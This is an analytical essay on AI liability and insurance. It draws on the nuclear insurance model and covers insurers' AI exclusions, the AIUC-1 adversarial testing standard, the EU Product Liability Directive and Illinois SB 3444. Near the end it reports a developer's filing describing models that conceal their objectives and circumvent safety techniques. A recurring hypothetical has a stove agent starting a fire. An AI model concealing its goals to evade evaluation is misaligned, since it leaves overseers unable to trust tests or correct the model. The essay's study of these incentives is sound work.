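Capping liability does not limit the harm an accident can do, as Kierans and colleagues point out. Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators don't pay to insure the harm above it. Suppose each reactor had a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident costing $100 billion. The expected cost of the $84 billion above the cap would be $840,000 per reactor per year, not much less than the average premium at a single-reactor site. If the chance were ten times higher, the subsidy would be $8.4 million. Nobody knows the chance precisely enough to say which figure is closer.

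The best defence of the cap is that unlimited liability would also leave victims unpaid if the operator went bankrupt. By making all the operators contribute, the Act provides more money than most of them could pay alone. But this is a defence of shared insurance rather than of the cap, because Congress could keep the second layer and let victims sue the responsible operator for the rest. Insurers do say, however, that the cap encourages them to offer as much cover as they do.

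American reactors have become more reliable, but it is hard to say how much insurance contributed. Every commercial reactor had both a federal regulator and insurers, so there are no uninsured plants to compare them with. After Three Mile Island, the NRC paid more attention to severe accidents, and in 1988 it asked every plant to look for its own weaknesses. Its inspectors documented 422 findings in 2019, more than 99 percent of them of very low significance. Competition in electricity markets also gave many operators a stronger reason to avoid shutdowns.

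The regulator and the reviewers also work closely together. INPO wrote a section of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the United States submitted for international review in 2026. The agency's executive director, Michael King, said at a conference in March 2026 that it was considering "pretty ambitious updates" to its oversight because the industry had performed well for so long (*Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026). Lighter oversight could be worth more to operators than any insurance discount. It would also show whether insurers and peer reviewers can keep standards high with less government help, but finding out this way would be risky.

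Accidents are too rare to settle the matter. Three Mile Island is the only significant American nuclear accident to have led to liability claims, and those claims cost too little to reach the second layer. American reactors have since run for very roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another accident like it, which implies with 95 percent confidence that such accidents happen less than about once every 1,500 reactor-years. Arceneaux and colleagues cite an estimate of core damage that works out at about once every 19,000 reactor-years, and the operating record is much too short to confirm it.

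### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout thinks lawmakers should apply the nuclear model to developers of the most capable AI models. His rules would cover events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be strictly liable for such an event, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Trout suggests that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their work rather than take more care. Henson also recommends strict liability for AI, with two layers of insurance.

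Trout thinks liability alone is not enough because a developer can't pay damages that exceed its assets. He also worries that the most successful developers will be the ones that most underestimate the danger. An insurance premium would make them pay now for a risk they might otherwise ignore.

Trout argues that competing insurers have little reason to pay for safety research that their rivals can use for free. He expects AI catastrophes to be so large that insurers would have to form a pool, as they did for nuclear reactors. A pool without rivals would benefit from its own research, and customers who disliked its advice couldn't switch to another insurer. Trout therefore expects the pool to monitor developers, study how accidents could happen and lobby for stricter regulation, though he doesn't think it could fully replace regulation.

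However, he also argues that insurers may do better than government agencies because markets discipline them, and a compulsory monopoly faces much less of that discipline. Trout suggests regulating its premiums or encouraging developers to form a mutual like NEIL. A mutual would have a strong incentive to limit its members' losses, but it would also have to confront those members.

The nuclear example provides little support for relying on insurers where regulation is weak. ANI uses a plant's NRC record when setting its premium, so the price partly reflects evidence that government inspectors collected. The United States has no agency that licenses frontier AI models and inspects their developers in the same way. An AI insurer would have to gather most of its evidence itself or trust what developers chose to show it.

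Reactors are also easier to compare than AI models. American commercial reactors come in two main types and run for decades, so a lesson from one plant can be useful at many others for years. AI developers replace their models so quickly that reviewers who visited every two years, as INPO's do, could miss several generations.

Nuclear engineers also know a good deal about how a reactor can fail. They trace possible sequences of failures, such as an earthquake that cuts the power to the cooling pumps, and estimate the probability of each step. Nobody has a comparable list of failures for AI agents, which can find routes to harm that their developers never considered. Insurers can still sell some cover without good estimates. The pool issued its first policy to a reactor operator 17 years before the first study to trace failures in this way appeared in 1975, and even later studies produced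 estimates of core damage that differed between plants by several orders of magnitude. But without good estimates, insurers will struggle to tell which AI developer deserves a lower price.

There are few leading AI developers, which would make it easier for them to watch one another but harder to raise enough money. If six developers shared a $200 billion loss equally, each would owe about $33 billion, compared with $158 million for a reactor. A second layer of that size might bankrupt the companies funding it. A much smaller layer would still give them a reason to monitor one another, but would leave most of a catastrophe uninsured.

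Peer review would also be harder for AI. INPO's members can usually share operating experience without revealing their costs and sales plans. An engineer who reviews a rival's AI model for safety might learn how the rival trained it. Independent inspectors working for the insurers would avoid some of this problem.

An AI insurance pool could still start with modest cover, as the nuclear insurers did, and sell it only to developers who agree to inspections. The cover would not pay for a catastrophe, but the insurers would lose their own money if they missed a fault, so they would have a reason to look for problems that a developer might prefer not to find.

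## The AI insurance market since 2025

Most American insurers have so far been preparing to exclude AI from their policies. The first nuclear insurers, by contrast, offered modest coverage and sent engineers to inspect the plants.

Until recently, business liability policies generally covered harm from AI because they didn't mention it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, introduced three optional forms that insurers can attach to a policy to remove this cover. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big "I", an insurance agents' association, describes the forms.

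| Form | Policy it changes | Harms it excludes if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms define generative AI broadly, as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". Suppose an appliance company sells stoves with a built-in AI agent, and its insurer attaches CG 35 08 to the policy. The insurer would still pay for a fire caused by a cracked thermostat. If the agent caused the fire by switching on the burner, the company would probably have to pay for the damage.

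The exclusion also gives companies another reason to keep poor records, in addition to those they already have under liability law. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and a log of the agent lighting the stove would prove it. A company without logs can say that nobody knows how the fire started.

### Who has filed, and who has followed through

American insurers usually need state regulators to approve new policy wording. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It cites a report in The Information that state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests. LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, lists Berkshire Hathaway,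 Chubb and Travelers among the insurers that have received approval.

W. R. Berkley wrote its own "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the managers of benefit plans. It removes coverage for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, this wording includes a supplier's use of AI.

An insurer may have an exclusion approved without using it. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. LaPorte cites industry estimates that a large majority of new commercial forms contain the language, but he is the marketing chief of a security company, and Lam is better placed to know. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes,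 2026) reported in September that most insurers were still silent on AI.

People in the industry also disagree about how much cover businesses have lost. The insurance broker Ryan Griffin argues in Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026) that existing policies still cover most AI losses, and that the exclusions to watch are in general liability. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes insurers adding broad exclusions to directors' and employment policies, and narrowing other policies by changing definitions, which a customer may notice only after making a claim. Both could be right about the policies they see. Insurers have obtained permission to reduce cover, and the coming renewals will show how many of them do so.

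### Why insurers hesitate

LaPorte gives the simplest reason, which is that generative AI has almost no history of claims. Developers also change their models so often that even a few years of claims might be a poor guide to future ones. Fenwick adds that insurers find AI systems opaque and the losses they cause hard to model.

Insurers can see that AI-related lawsuits are increasing. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found a 978 percent rise from 2021 to 2025. Most of the litigation so far concerns intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors, and much of it has little to do with alignment. Evidence that an agent does what its developer intends won't reassure an insurer worried about where the developer got its training data.

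Insurers also fear that one model could fail for many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells $25 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of losing the full amount. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $250 million. If the failures are independent, $500 million will be enough in more than 99 percent of years. But if all the companies use the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $25 billion about once a century. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money available. CSIS compares this kind of risk to terrorism or a pandemic.

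A customer's evidence that it uses AI carefully does little to address that risk. The useful evidence concerns the shared model, and the model's developer holds most of it. The developer isn't a party to its customers' policies, but it could still profit from evidence that convinced their insurers. If 10,000 businesses each saved $5,000 a year on insurance by choosing one developer's model, they would save $50 million a year together. The developer could capture part of that by charging more or winning customers from its rivals.

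For this to happen, insurers would have to know which model each customer uses. According to a CSIS paper, they generally can't see which models their customers run, what the models are used for, or whether the safeguards that customers describe exist. The paper describes this lack of information as the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI, because solving it would make the others easier to solve.

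### What insurers will sell

A few insurers have instead started to sell cover that names AI. In June 2026 CFC, a specialist insurer, added AI wording to seven of its product lines, including professional liability and cyber insurance. Beazley asks applicants how they govern their AI and makes the answers a condition of cover.

Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgages. The company did its own evaluation of the tool, so test evidence mattered to the insurer in this case. But a mortgage screener is close to the best case for such evidence. It makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, so an evaluator can estimate its error rate from a large sample, which is much harder for a general-purpose agent.

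Testudo and Armilla sell policies as coverholders, companies that insurers in the Lloyd's of London market authorise to act for them. Testudo designed its policy to cover injuries, property damage, financial losses, defamation, infringement and data leaks that result from a generative AI system's output. It expects to sell mainly to businesses that build other companies' AI into their work, such as a shop with a customer service chatbot.

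Big “I” reports that Testudo will not yet insure companies that develop AI, sell it as a service, or customise a foundation model into their own product. The stated reason is that ordinary technology policies already cover them. Testudo also promises that there will be no "invasive, time-consuming audits". This appeals to busy companies, and even more to companies whose agents would do badly in an audit. An insurer that doesn't inspect may therefore end up with riskier customers than it expected, and competition makes it harder for any one insurer to insist on inspections.

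These policies also have low limits. CSIS puts the highest at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That may be enough for a shop whose chatbot gives bad advice, but a developer facing lawsuits over a widely used model could easily need much more.

### What the AIUC-1 standard tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers insurance alongside AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. This arrangement resembles the nuclear one more closely than Testudo's policy does, because outsiders examine the agent. The compliance company Aguardic counts 49 requirements in the standard, across six domains, and points out that some need technical controls and others need only the right documents and processes.

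Several of the standard's requirements are tests of the agent's behaviour. Qualified outsiders must attack the agent to try to make it misbehave, according to the text reproduced by LatticeFlow AI. At least every three months, outsiders must also check whether the agent invents answers or strays outside its intended scope, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. They must also check its tool calls, which are the actions it takes in other software. Tool calls are probably the most important thing to test in an agent with access to a stove or a bank account.

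Other requirements concern safeguards around the model, such as filters that stop it from leaking personal data and limits on what its tools can do. These count as evidence of controllability. A third group covers paperwork, such as written policies on what data goes into the agent and what happens to its output. The certification scheme combines adversarial testing with an audit of policies, processes and operational controls by BSI, the British standards body.

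Paperwork has some value to an insurer because a company that has written down who can switch off its AI agent is more likely to switch it off in time. But two companies could have identical written procedures and agents with very different failure rates, so the results of behavioural tests should affect the premium more.

Those results have limits too. According to an unsigned article on the website AgentCertified, AIUC puts an agent through more than 5,000 adversarial simulations before insuring it. If an agent passed all 5,000, an insurer could be 95 percent confident that it failed fewer than about one in 1,700 attacks of that kind. An agent that faces a million such attacks a year could still fail hundreds of times. Passing would also be little evidence of how an agent handles attacks the simulations left out, or of whether it misbehaves without being attacked.

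Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says that companies fix the weaknesses testers find before the final audit report is issued. This makes the agent safer when it reaches customers. But if the developer fixes only the weaknesses that the successful attacks exposed, passing the same tests again proves much less than passing them the first time. An insurer should ask for both the initial and final results, and for a new set of attacks after the repairs.

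The company seeking certification appoints the testers, which gives the testers a reason to be lenient. An agent's certificate can also go out of date before the next quarterly test if the developer replaces the underlying model.

### How evidence can change a premium

Suppose a company wants $50 million of cover for an agent. The insurer's best estimate is a 1 percent chance per year of a full loss, so the expected loss is $0.5 million. But it has little data, and thinks the chance could be as high as 5 percent, which would make the expected loss $2.5 million. It adds a risk load equal to half the gap between the two figures. Leaving out expenses, the premium is

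$0.5m + ½ × ($2.5m − $0.5m) = $1.5m.

Two thirds of this price is for uncertainty. The table shows how different evidence would change it.

| What the insurer believes after seeing the evidence | Expected loss | Risk load | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent, possibly 5 percent (no evidence) | $0.5m | $1m | $1.5m |
| 1 percent, possibly 1.5 percent | $0.5m | $0.125m | $0.625m |
| 3 percent, possibly 5 percent | $1.5m | $0.5m | $2m |
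| 3 percent, with almost no doubt | $1.5m | Almost nothing | About $1.5m |

In the second row, the company saves $875,000 a year by proving that its agent's failure rate is predictable, even though the insurer's best estimate of the risk hasn't changed. In the last row, the company shows that its agent is three times as dangerous as the insurer thought, but it pays about the same as before because the insurer no longer charges extra for uncertainty.

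In the third row, a company that finds weak evidence of a higher risk would pay $500,000 more if it shared what it found, so it would rather keep quiet. Suppose the test costs $100,000 and could lead only to the second or third row. If the company can hide a bad result, it risks only the cost of the test, and it will run the test if it sees at least an 11 percent chance of a good result. If it had to show the insurer either result, it would want at least a 44 percent chance.

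Forcing companies to disclose all their test results makes each result more believable, but may also mean that fewer companies run the test. A company might still run it if it expects to fix what it finds. An insurer can avoid this problem by refusing to sell cover without a test.

The insurer could also treat withheld results as bad ones. If it knew that an applicant had tested its agent but not shared the results, it could charge $2 million. The applicant would then gain nothing by hiding a bad result. But an insurer that promises not to audit its customers has little chance of telling an applicant that hid a bad result from one that never tested.

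Insurers can often cancel a policy if the applicant lied on the application, but this helps only if they asked the right question. A company that ran ten tests and shared the best three can truthfully answer yes to "Do you test your agents?" Insurers would learn more by asking for a list of every test, including abandoned ones, or by choosing the tester, as Munich Re did when it ran its own evaluation of the mortgage tool. Applicants have another reason to resist such requests, because a plaintiff's lawyer may later demand whatever the insurer received. The nuclear industry keeps its peer reviews confidential partly for this reason.

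### Does anyone get a discount?

There appears to be no public record of an insurer reducing a premium by a stated amount because an AI system tested well. The clearest example would be AIUC, which AgentCertified says ties its prices to audit results, but AgentCertified is an unsigned website, which makes it weak evidence, and it gives no prices. LaPorte, whose company sells documented controls, says that they give underwriters something concrete to price favourably.

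A smaller benefit has better support. Griffin, the broker, writes in Risk & Insurance that organisations with documented controls and a clear account of their exposure spend much less time convincing underwriters. An applicant's answers to Beazley's questions also affect whether it can get cover at all.

Getting insured can be worth far more to a company than a discount on its premium. CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant insurance. If a small company needs a policy to win a contract that would earn it $2 million, the evidence that persuades the insurer is worth up to $2 million, whatever the premium. Certification also appeals to companies partly because it helps them sell. Fin suggests that certified companies display their AIUC-1 badge on their websites and in sales material. Customers who trust the badge reward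 the company for its test results, even if the insurer never changes its price.

But this reward depends on passing, and a company that has passed gains little from being much safer than the standard requires. Premiums that followed the failure rate would give it a reason to keep improving.

### What cyber insurance achieved

Insurers have been through something similar with computer security. In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya hit companies including Maersk, Merck and Mondelez. Companies without cyber insurance tried to claim on property policies that didn't mention cyberattacks, and insurers resisted. Griffin recounts in Risk & Insurance that property insurers then began to file exclusions, and he expects a large AI loss to set off the same process.

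The hopeful view of AI insurance relies on the example of cyber insurance. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that does not represent the OECD's views, describes how cyber insurers require applicants to fill in long questionnaires and charge lower premiums to those with good safeguards. It says this raised standards across the economy, and it calls on insurers to do the same for AI by offering full cover only to companies that test their systems, document their models and plan for incidents.

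Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* has a specific example. As insurers grew nervous about cyber risk in the 2010s, multi-factor authentication became standard practice. (This is a log-in that requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.)

The CSIS paper says that underwriters' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice. It also says that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a way to verify what customers told them, so they could price risk but not discipline it. These statements can both be true if insurers were good at getting companies to adopt visible safeguards but poor at finding out how well the safeguards worked.

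An insurer can reward testing only if it can verify it. Suppose thorough testing cuts a company's expected loss from $100,000 to $50,000 a year. An insurer that can check who tests will charge those companies $50,000 less. Now suppose the insurer relies on a questionnaire, every company says that it tests, and half of them are telling the truth. The insurer has to charge everyone the average, $75,000. A company then lowers its premium by saying that it tests, whether or not it does.

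EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026), by a scholar at Tufts University, explains why cyber insurers found it difficult to check their customers' security. An insurer may need deep technical expertise and intrusive access to a customer's systems, and attackers' methods change quickly enough to make old data unreliable. Insurers improved as they saw more incidents, but the government also became more active after an attack on a major American oil pipeline, so better security since then is not entirely due to insurers. According to the article, AI will probably be harder for insurers than cyber risk because the technology is more complex and changing faster.

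The OECD article gives no figures on whether companies with good questionnaire answers suffered fewer attacks. Its other historical example is the 2008 financial crisis. Insurers had guaranteed mortgage securities that they didn't understand, and some needed bailouts. The authors conclude that insurers should demand more transparency, but an insurer could just as reasonably conclude that it should avoid products it can't assess, which the new exclusions allow.

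The hopeful view has stronger examples outside computing. CSIS says that fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and that state and local governments usually adopt its model codes. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose researchers have since checked Waymo's crash record. The paper also quotes Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, who told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that underwriting standards "often act as a form of guardrails". Aon earns money when companies buy insurance, but the fire codes support his claim. However, lessons about buildings stay useful much longer than lessons about AI models.

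If AI insurance follows the cyber pattern, insurers will probably first demand safeguards that are as easy to check as a second log-in step. An insurer might require human approval before an agent spends more than $1,000, or a timer that cuts the power to an empty kitchen. These controls are a sensible start for a business that uses someone else's model, but they give the model's developer little reason to find out whether the model itself is well aligned.

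### The developers' own cover

The leading developers can buy some insurance, but far less than they might need. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported in October that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with Aon's help. Another source told the newspaper that the real figure was much lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the billions that lawsuits could cost.

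The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI was considering a form of self-insurance, setting aside some of its roughly $60 billion in investor funds. Anthropic was already using its own money towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers (2026) confirms in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not cover the full settlement.

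Better alignment evidence would not have solved this problem, because the largest claims were about copyright. But Anthropic also warned about accidents in its October 2026 filing, made before it sold shares to the public. It said the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

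Companies list such risks partly to keep shareholders from later accusing them of hiding anything, so the passage is a poor guide to how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about the insurance market, because Anthropic had a strong interest in looking safe to investors and still could not tell them that it had enough cover.

With so little cover available, a discount can't be worth much to a developer. If a developer pays 3 percent a year for $300 million of cover, a 20 percent discount for outstanding alignment evidence would save it $1.8 million a year, which might pay a few safety researchers.

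Self-insurance gives a large developer a better incentive in one respect. If it pays for all the harm it causes, it saves a dollar for every dollar of harm it prevents, without having to convince an underwriter. Anthropic has also given some customers uncapped indemnities, according to Sellers. These are promises to cover certain losses without limit, so the company would bear some costs that would otherwise fall on its customers. CSIS says AI vendors more often cap their liability, which leaves the remaining risk with the businesses that use their models, and then with consumers.

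Liability gives a company no financial incentive to prevent harm beyond what it can pay. A developer with $60 billion would bear all of a $50 million loss. If it caused $500 billion of harm, more than four fifths would fall on other people, and reducing the harm to $400 billion would save the company nothing. A small business with $5 million in assets reaches this limit much sooner, and if its insurer has excluded AI, the victim of a $50 million accident may recover only a tenth of the loss. A company that insures itself also has no outside insurer who might ask to see its test results.

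Those results may also become harder to trust. Nolan reports that Anthropic, in its filing, describes models getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and warns that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An insurer that accepted this would have to widen its range of possible losses even if the models passed every test. In the premium example, if a passed test left the upper estimate at 4 percent instead of 1.5 percent, the premium would fall by only $250,000.

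## The EU Product Liability Directive and Illinois SB 3444: legal consequences for safety records

Courts and legislatures can make a company hand over its test results. An insurer can't, though it can refuse to cover a company that hides them. Under the EU Product Liability Directive, which starts to apply in December 2026, a company that withholds safety records from a court is likely to lose the case. Earlier that year, Illinois senators considered SB 3444, a bill that would have excused AI developers from liability for some of the worst accidents if they published safety documents. This would have rewarded publication but given developers less reason to find out whether their models were dangerous.

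The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the EU market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under a directive from 1985. All 27 member states must pass national laws to implement the new directive by the same date. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a progress report by the law firm Reed Smith.

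### Software as a product

Like American product liability, the Directive requires an injured person to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Software counts as a product whether the user installs it or reaches it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. American courts have not settled either point. The European Union excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product, so a developer could still argue that a chatbot's harmful answer is information rather than a product.

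The EU directive also treats a company that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and its rules can apply from the product's first commercial use in the EU even if nobody sells it. In principle, the directive could therefore cover a model that a developer runs only internally in Europe, which American product liability does not cover. It would not have helped Hugging Face, though, because only individuals can claim, not companies. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. They can't claim for a purely financial loss.

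The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split on the question.

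Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product's ability to keep learning after its release affects its safety. Suppose the stove agent learns from a household's routine that dinner is at seven, and one evening it preheats a pan of oil in an empty kitchen. The developer never programmed this behaviour or saw it in testing. According to the Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that results. The developer also can't protect itself by listing every conceivable side effect in the manual.

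Under the Directive, a court can't find the old version of a product defective solely because a better one exists, so a developer can ship a safer update without conceding that the previous version was defective.

### When a company withholds its records

Many European countries have traditionally given claimants much less access to a company's internal documents than American courts do. Under the European Union's new rules, once a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Judges can restrict who sees a trade secret. The company may also have to compile or organise its records into a new document. The law firm Reed Smith warns clients that in many member states disclosure could include messages with their in-house lawyers.

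If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. The company may try to prove otherwise, which is difficult without showing its records.

Suppose the resident claims €1 million for the fire, and the developer has a log showing that the agent often lit burners in empty kitchens. If the developer discloses the log, it has a 95 percent chance of losing and expects to pay €950,000. If it could withhold the log without penalty, its chance of losing might be 40 percent, so withholding would save it an expected €550,000. If the presumption raises that chance to 90 percent, withholding the log saves only €50,000.

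The presumption also makes a reassuring log more valuable. If a developer with such a log has a 20 percent chance of losing, disclosing the log instead of withholding it saves €200,000 under the old rule and €700,000 under the new one. A judge can also reasonably suspect that a developer that still refuses to disclose its log is hiding unfavorable evidence.

The small remaining gain in the example still matters, because a company with a damning record might prefer the presumption to letting the claimant read the record. The presumption covers only the defect, so the claimant may still have trouble proving causation. A court also has to at least suspect that a record exists before it can penalise the company for withholding it. Deleted logs are harder to deal with, because the duty applies to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a company can argue that a log it routinely deletes after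 30 days no longer is.

Disclosure doesn't reach tests that a company never ran, but other presumptions make it risky to have no evidence. A court also presumes a defect when:

- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, including a rule that requires it to keep logs;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes;
- technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

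A stove agent that starts a fire in an empty kitchen probably fits the second description. This is close to Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, except that the court presumes a defect instead of carelessness. The third presumption deals with opacity. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant can show that her difficulties in proving her case are excessive without explaining how the AI system works. The court can presume causation on similar grounds. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive", which could help claimants further.

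The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but it needs evidence. Thorough tests and complete logs might show that the agent was working properly and that the resident had set the timer herself. Without them, the developer would have little evidence to offer. The rules do less about Wagner's toxic chemicals, because a claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. She may be unable to do that if nobody has studied the chemical, so the manufacturer can still benefit from not testing.

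### Responsibility for what the developer can update

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The European Union doesn't allow this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. If an update in the stove agent's third year makes the agent misread calendar entries, the developer is as liable for that defect as for one present on the first day.

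Control in this legal sense is different from controllability. A developer that can send an update to a million homes has legal control, even if none of its engineers knows how to stop the agent from lighting stoves. A developer that admits it can't fix a model must therefore still pay for the harm, so it has a reason to withdraw the model or limit what it can do until it finds a fix.

Developers can reduce this responsibility by giving up control. A company that publishes a model's weights commercially is liable for defects present at release, but it can't update copies on other people's computers, so it may avoid liability for defects that arise later. An appliance company that substantially modifies the model and sells the result becomes a manufacturer too. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. Like the causation problem discussed earlier, these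 rules give some developers a legal reason to prefer open release, even though they could not then recall a faulty model.

The longer period of responsibility is more useful for hosted models because it gives developers a reason to keep testing after release, when they know far more about how people use the model.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The Directive keeps one defence based on unpredictability, the development risk defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. According to the Directive's recitals, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, not the manufacturer's own knowledge.

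This largely prevents a single company from gaining by staying ignorant. Suppose university researchers have published a test that reveals the stove agent's fault. A developer that never read their paper can't use the defence, and neither can one that read it and decided not to run the test. Both would pay the same damages as a developer that ran the test and ignored the result. The manufacturer must also prove the defence, so it would need to know the research well enough to show that no available method would have revealed the fault.

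How broadly a court describes the defect could decide the case, as it can with foreseeability in American negligence law. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that this agent would treat a dinner appointment as an instruction to preheat. But researchers have long known that AI agents misinterpret instructions, and a developer could have tested whether its agent ever lit an unattended stove. If the court describes the defect as a tendency to act on misread instructions, the defence should usually fail for AI agents, even if the developer proves that the individual act was unpredictable.

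The defence also weakens while the product stays within the manufacturer's control. If a fault was undiscoverable when the agent was released in January, but a new method could have revealed it by June, the developer will probably struggle to use the defence for a fire in September. A developer that hosts a model therefore has to keep up with other people's research.

Developers can still benefit from the defence if the whole industry stays ignorant of a fault. A few companies do much of the research on frontier models, and they can keep their methods secret. Suppose five developers each sell an agent with the same fault, which no known test can detect and which causes €40 million of harm a year per developer. All five can use the defence. If one of them publishes a test for the fault, all five may have to pay for any harm that continues. A developer that can't yet fix the fault would lose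 €40 million a year by publishing, so it would rather keep the test secret or not invent it.

A developer that has already fixed its own agent has the opposite incentive, because publishing the test costs it nothing in damages and exposes each of its four rivals to €40 million a year until they fix theirs. The defence may therefore encourage companies to share methods for finding faults they have already fixed, while discouraging research into faults nobody knows how to fix. It is also unclear whether an unpublished method counts as accessible knowledge. A court would probably not accept the defence from a company whose own secret test had found the defect, since the test proves the defect could be discovered, but the company's rivals would have a better argument for using it.

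Member states can exclude the defence. Finland has never applied it and proposes to continue excluding it. According to CMS (2026), other member states have so far taken the opposite position. Reed Smith reports that Hungary limits the defence for medicines and that Germany excludes it for genetic engineering products. Faegre Drinker lists Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the Czech Republic among the countries whose drafts keep it.

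A country could also exclude the defence for AI alone, if it can show that doing so is proportionate and in the public interest. It would have to notify the Commission and usually wait up to six months for an opinion. In the example, each developer would then owe the €40 million whether or not anyone could detect the fault, and inventing a test for it would be the first step towards reducing that bill.

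### The shield in SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. Under the bill, developers of frontier models would not have been liable for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The definition also required that the model had caused or materially enabled the harm, either by contributing to the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

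To qualify for the shield, the developer had to publish a safety protocol describing how it tests for such dangers and responds to them, and follow that protocol before release. It also had to publish a transparency report summarizing its test results and what it had done about the risks. It lost the shield only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so ordinary carelessness and abnormal danger were no longer grounds for liability.

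Because a critical harm had a minimum size, a developer could have owed less for causing more damage. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an agent that breaks into a power company on its own and does $900 million of damage. The developer could owe the full amount, but would owe nothing if the same agent did $1.1 billion of damage.

The bill also set no passing standard for the tests. A developer could publish poor results, describe a few steps it had taken and still receive the liability shield, whereas certification schemes usually require a company to satisfy an outside party. The developer could redact trade secrets and proprietary information, and the bill named no official to check whether the redactions were justified. It could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of one it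 had already evaluated.

A developer with poor test results could have gained a great deal from the shield. Suppose a model has a fault that creates a 1 percent chance of a $5 billion attack. Thorough tests costing $1 million would find the fault, and a $15 million fix would remove it. Assume that without the shield, the victims would win unless the developer had fixed the fault. Assume that with the shield, a developer that found the fault and released the model without fixing it would have a 40 percent chance of being found reckless. A developer that ran only shallow tests would have no chance of being found reckless. The table leaves out the trivial cost of the shallow tests.

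| What the developer does | Expected cost without the shield | Expected cost with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Runs shallow tests and releases the model | $50m | $0 |
| Runs thorough tests and releases it without a fix | $51m | $21m |
| Runs thorough tests and fixes the fault | $16m | $16m |

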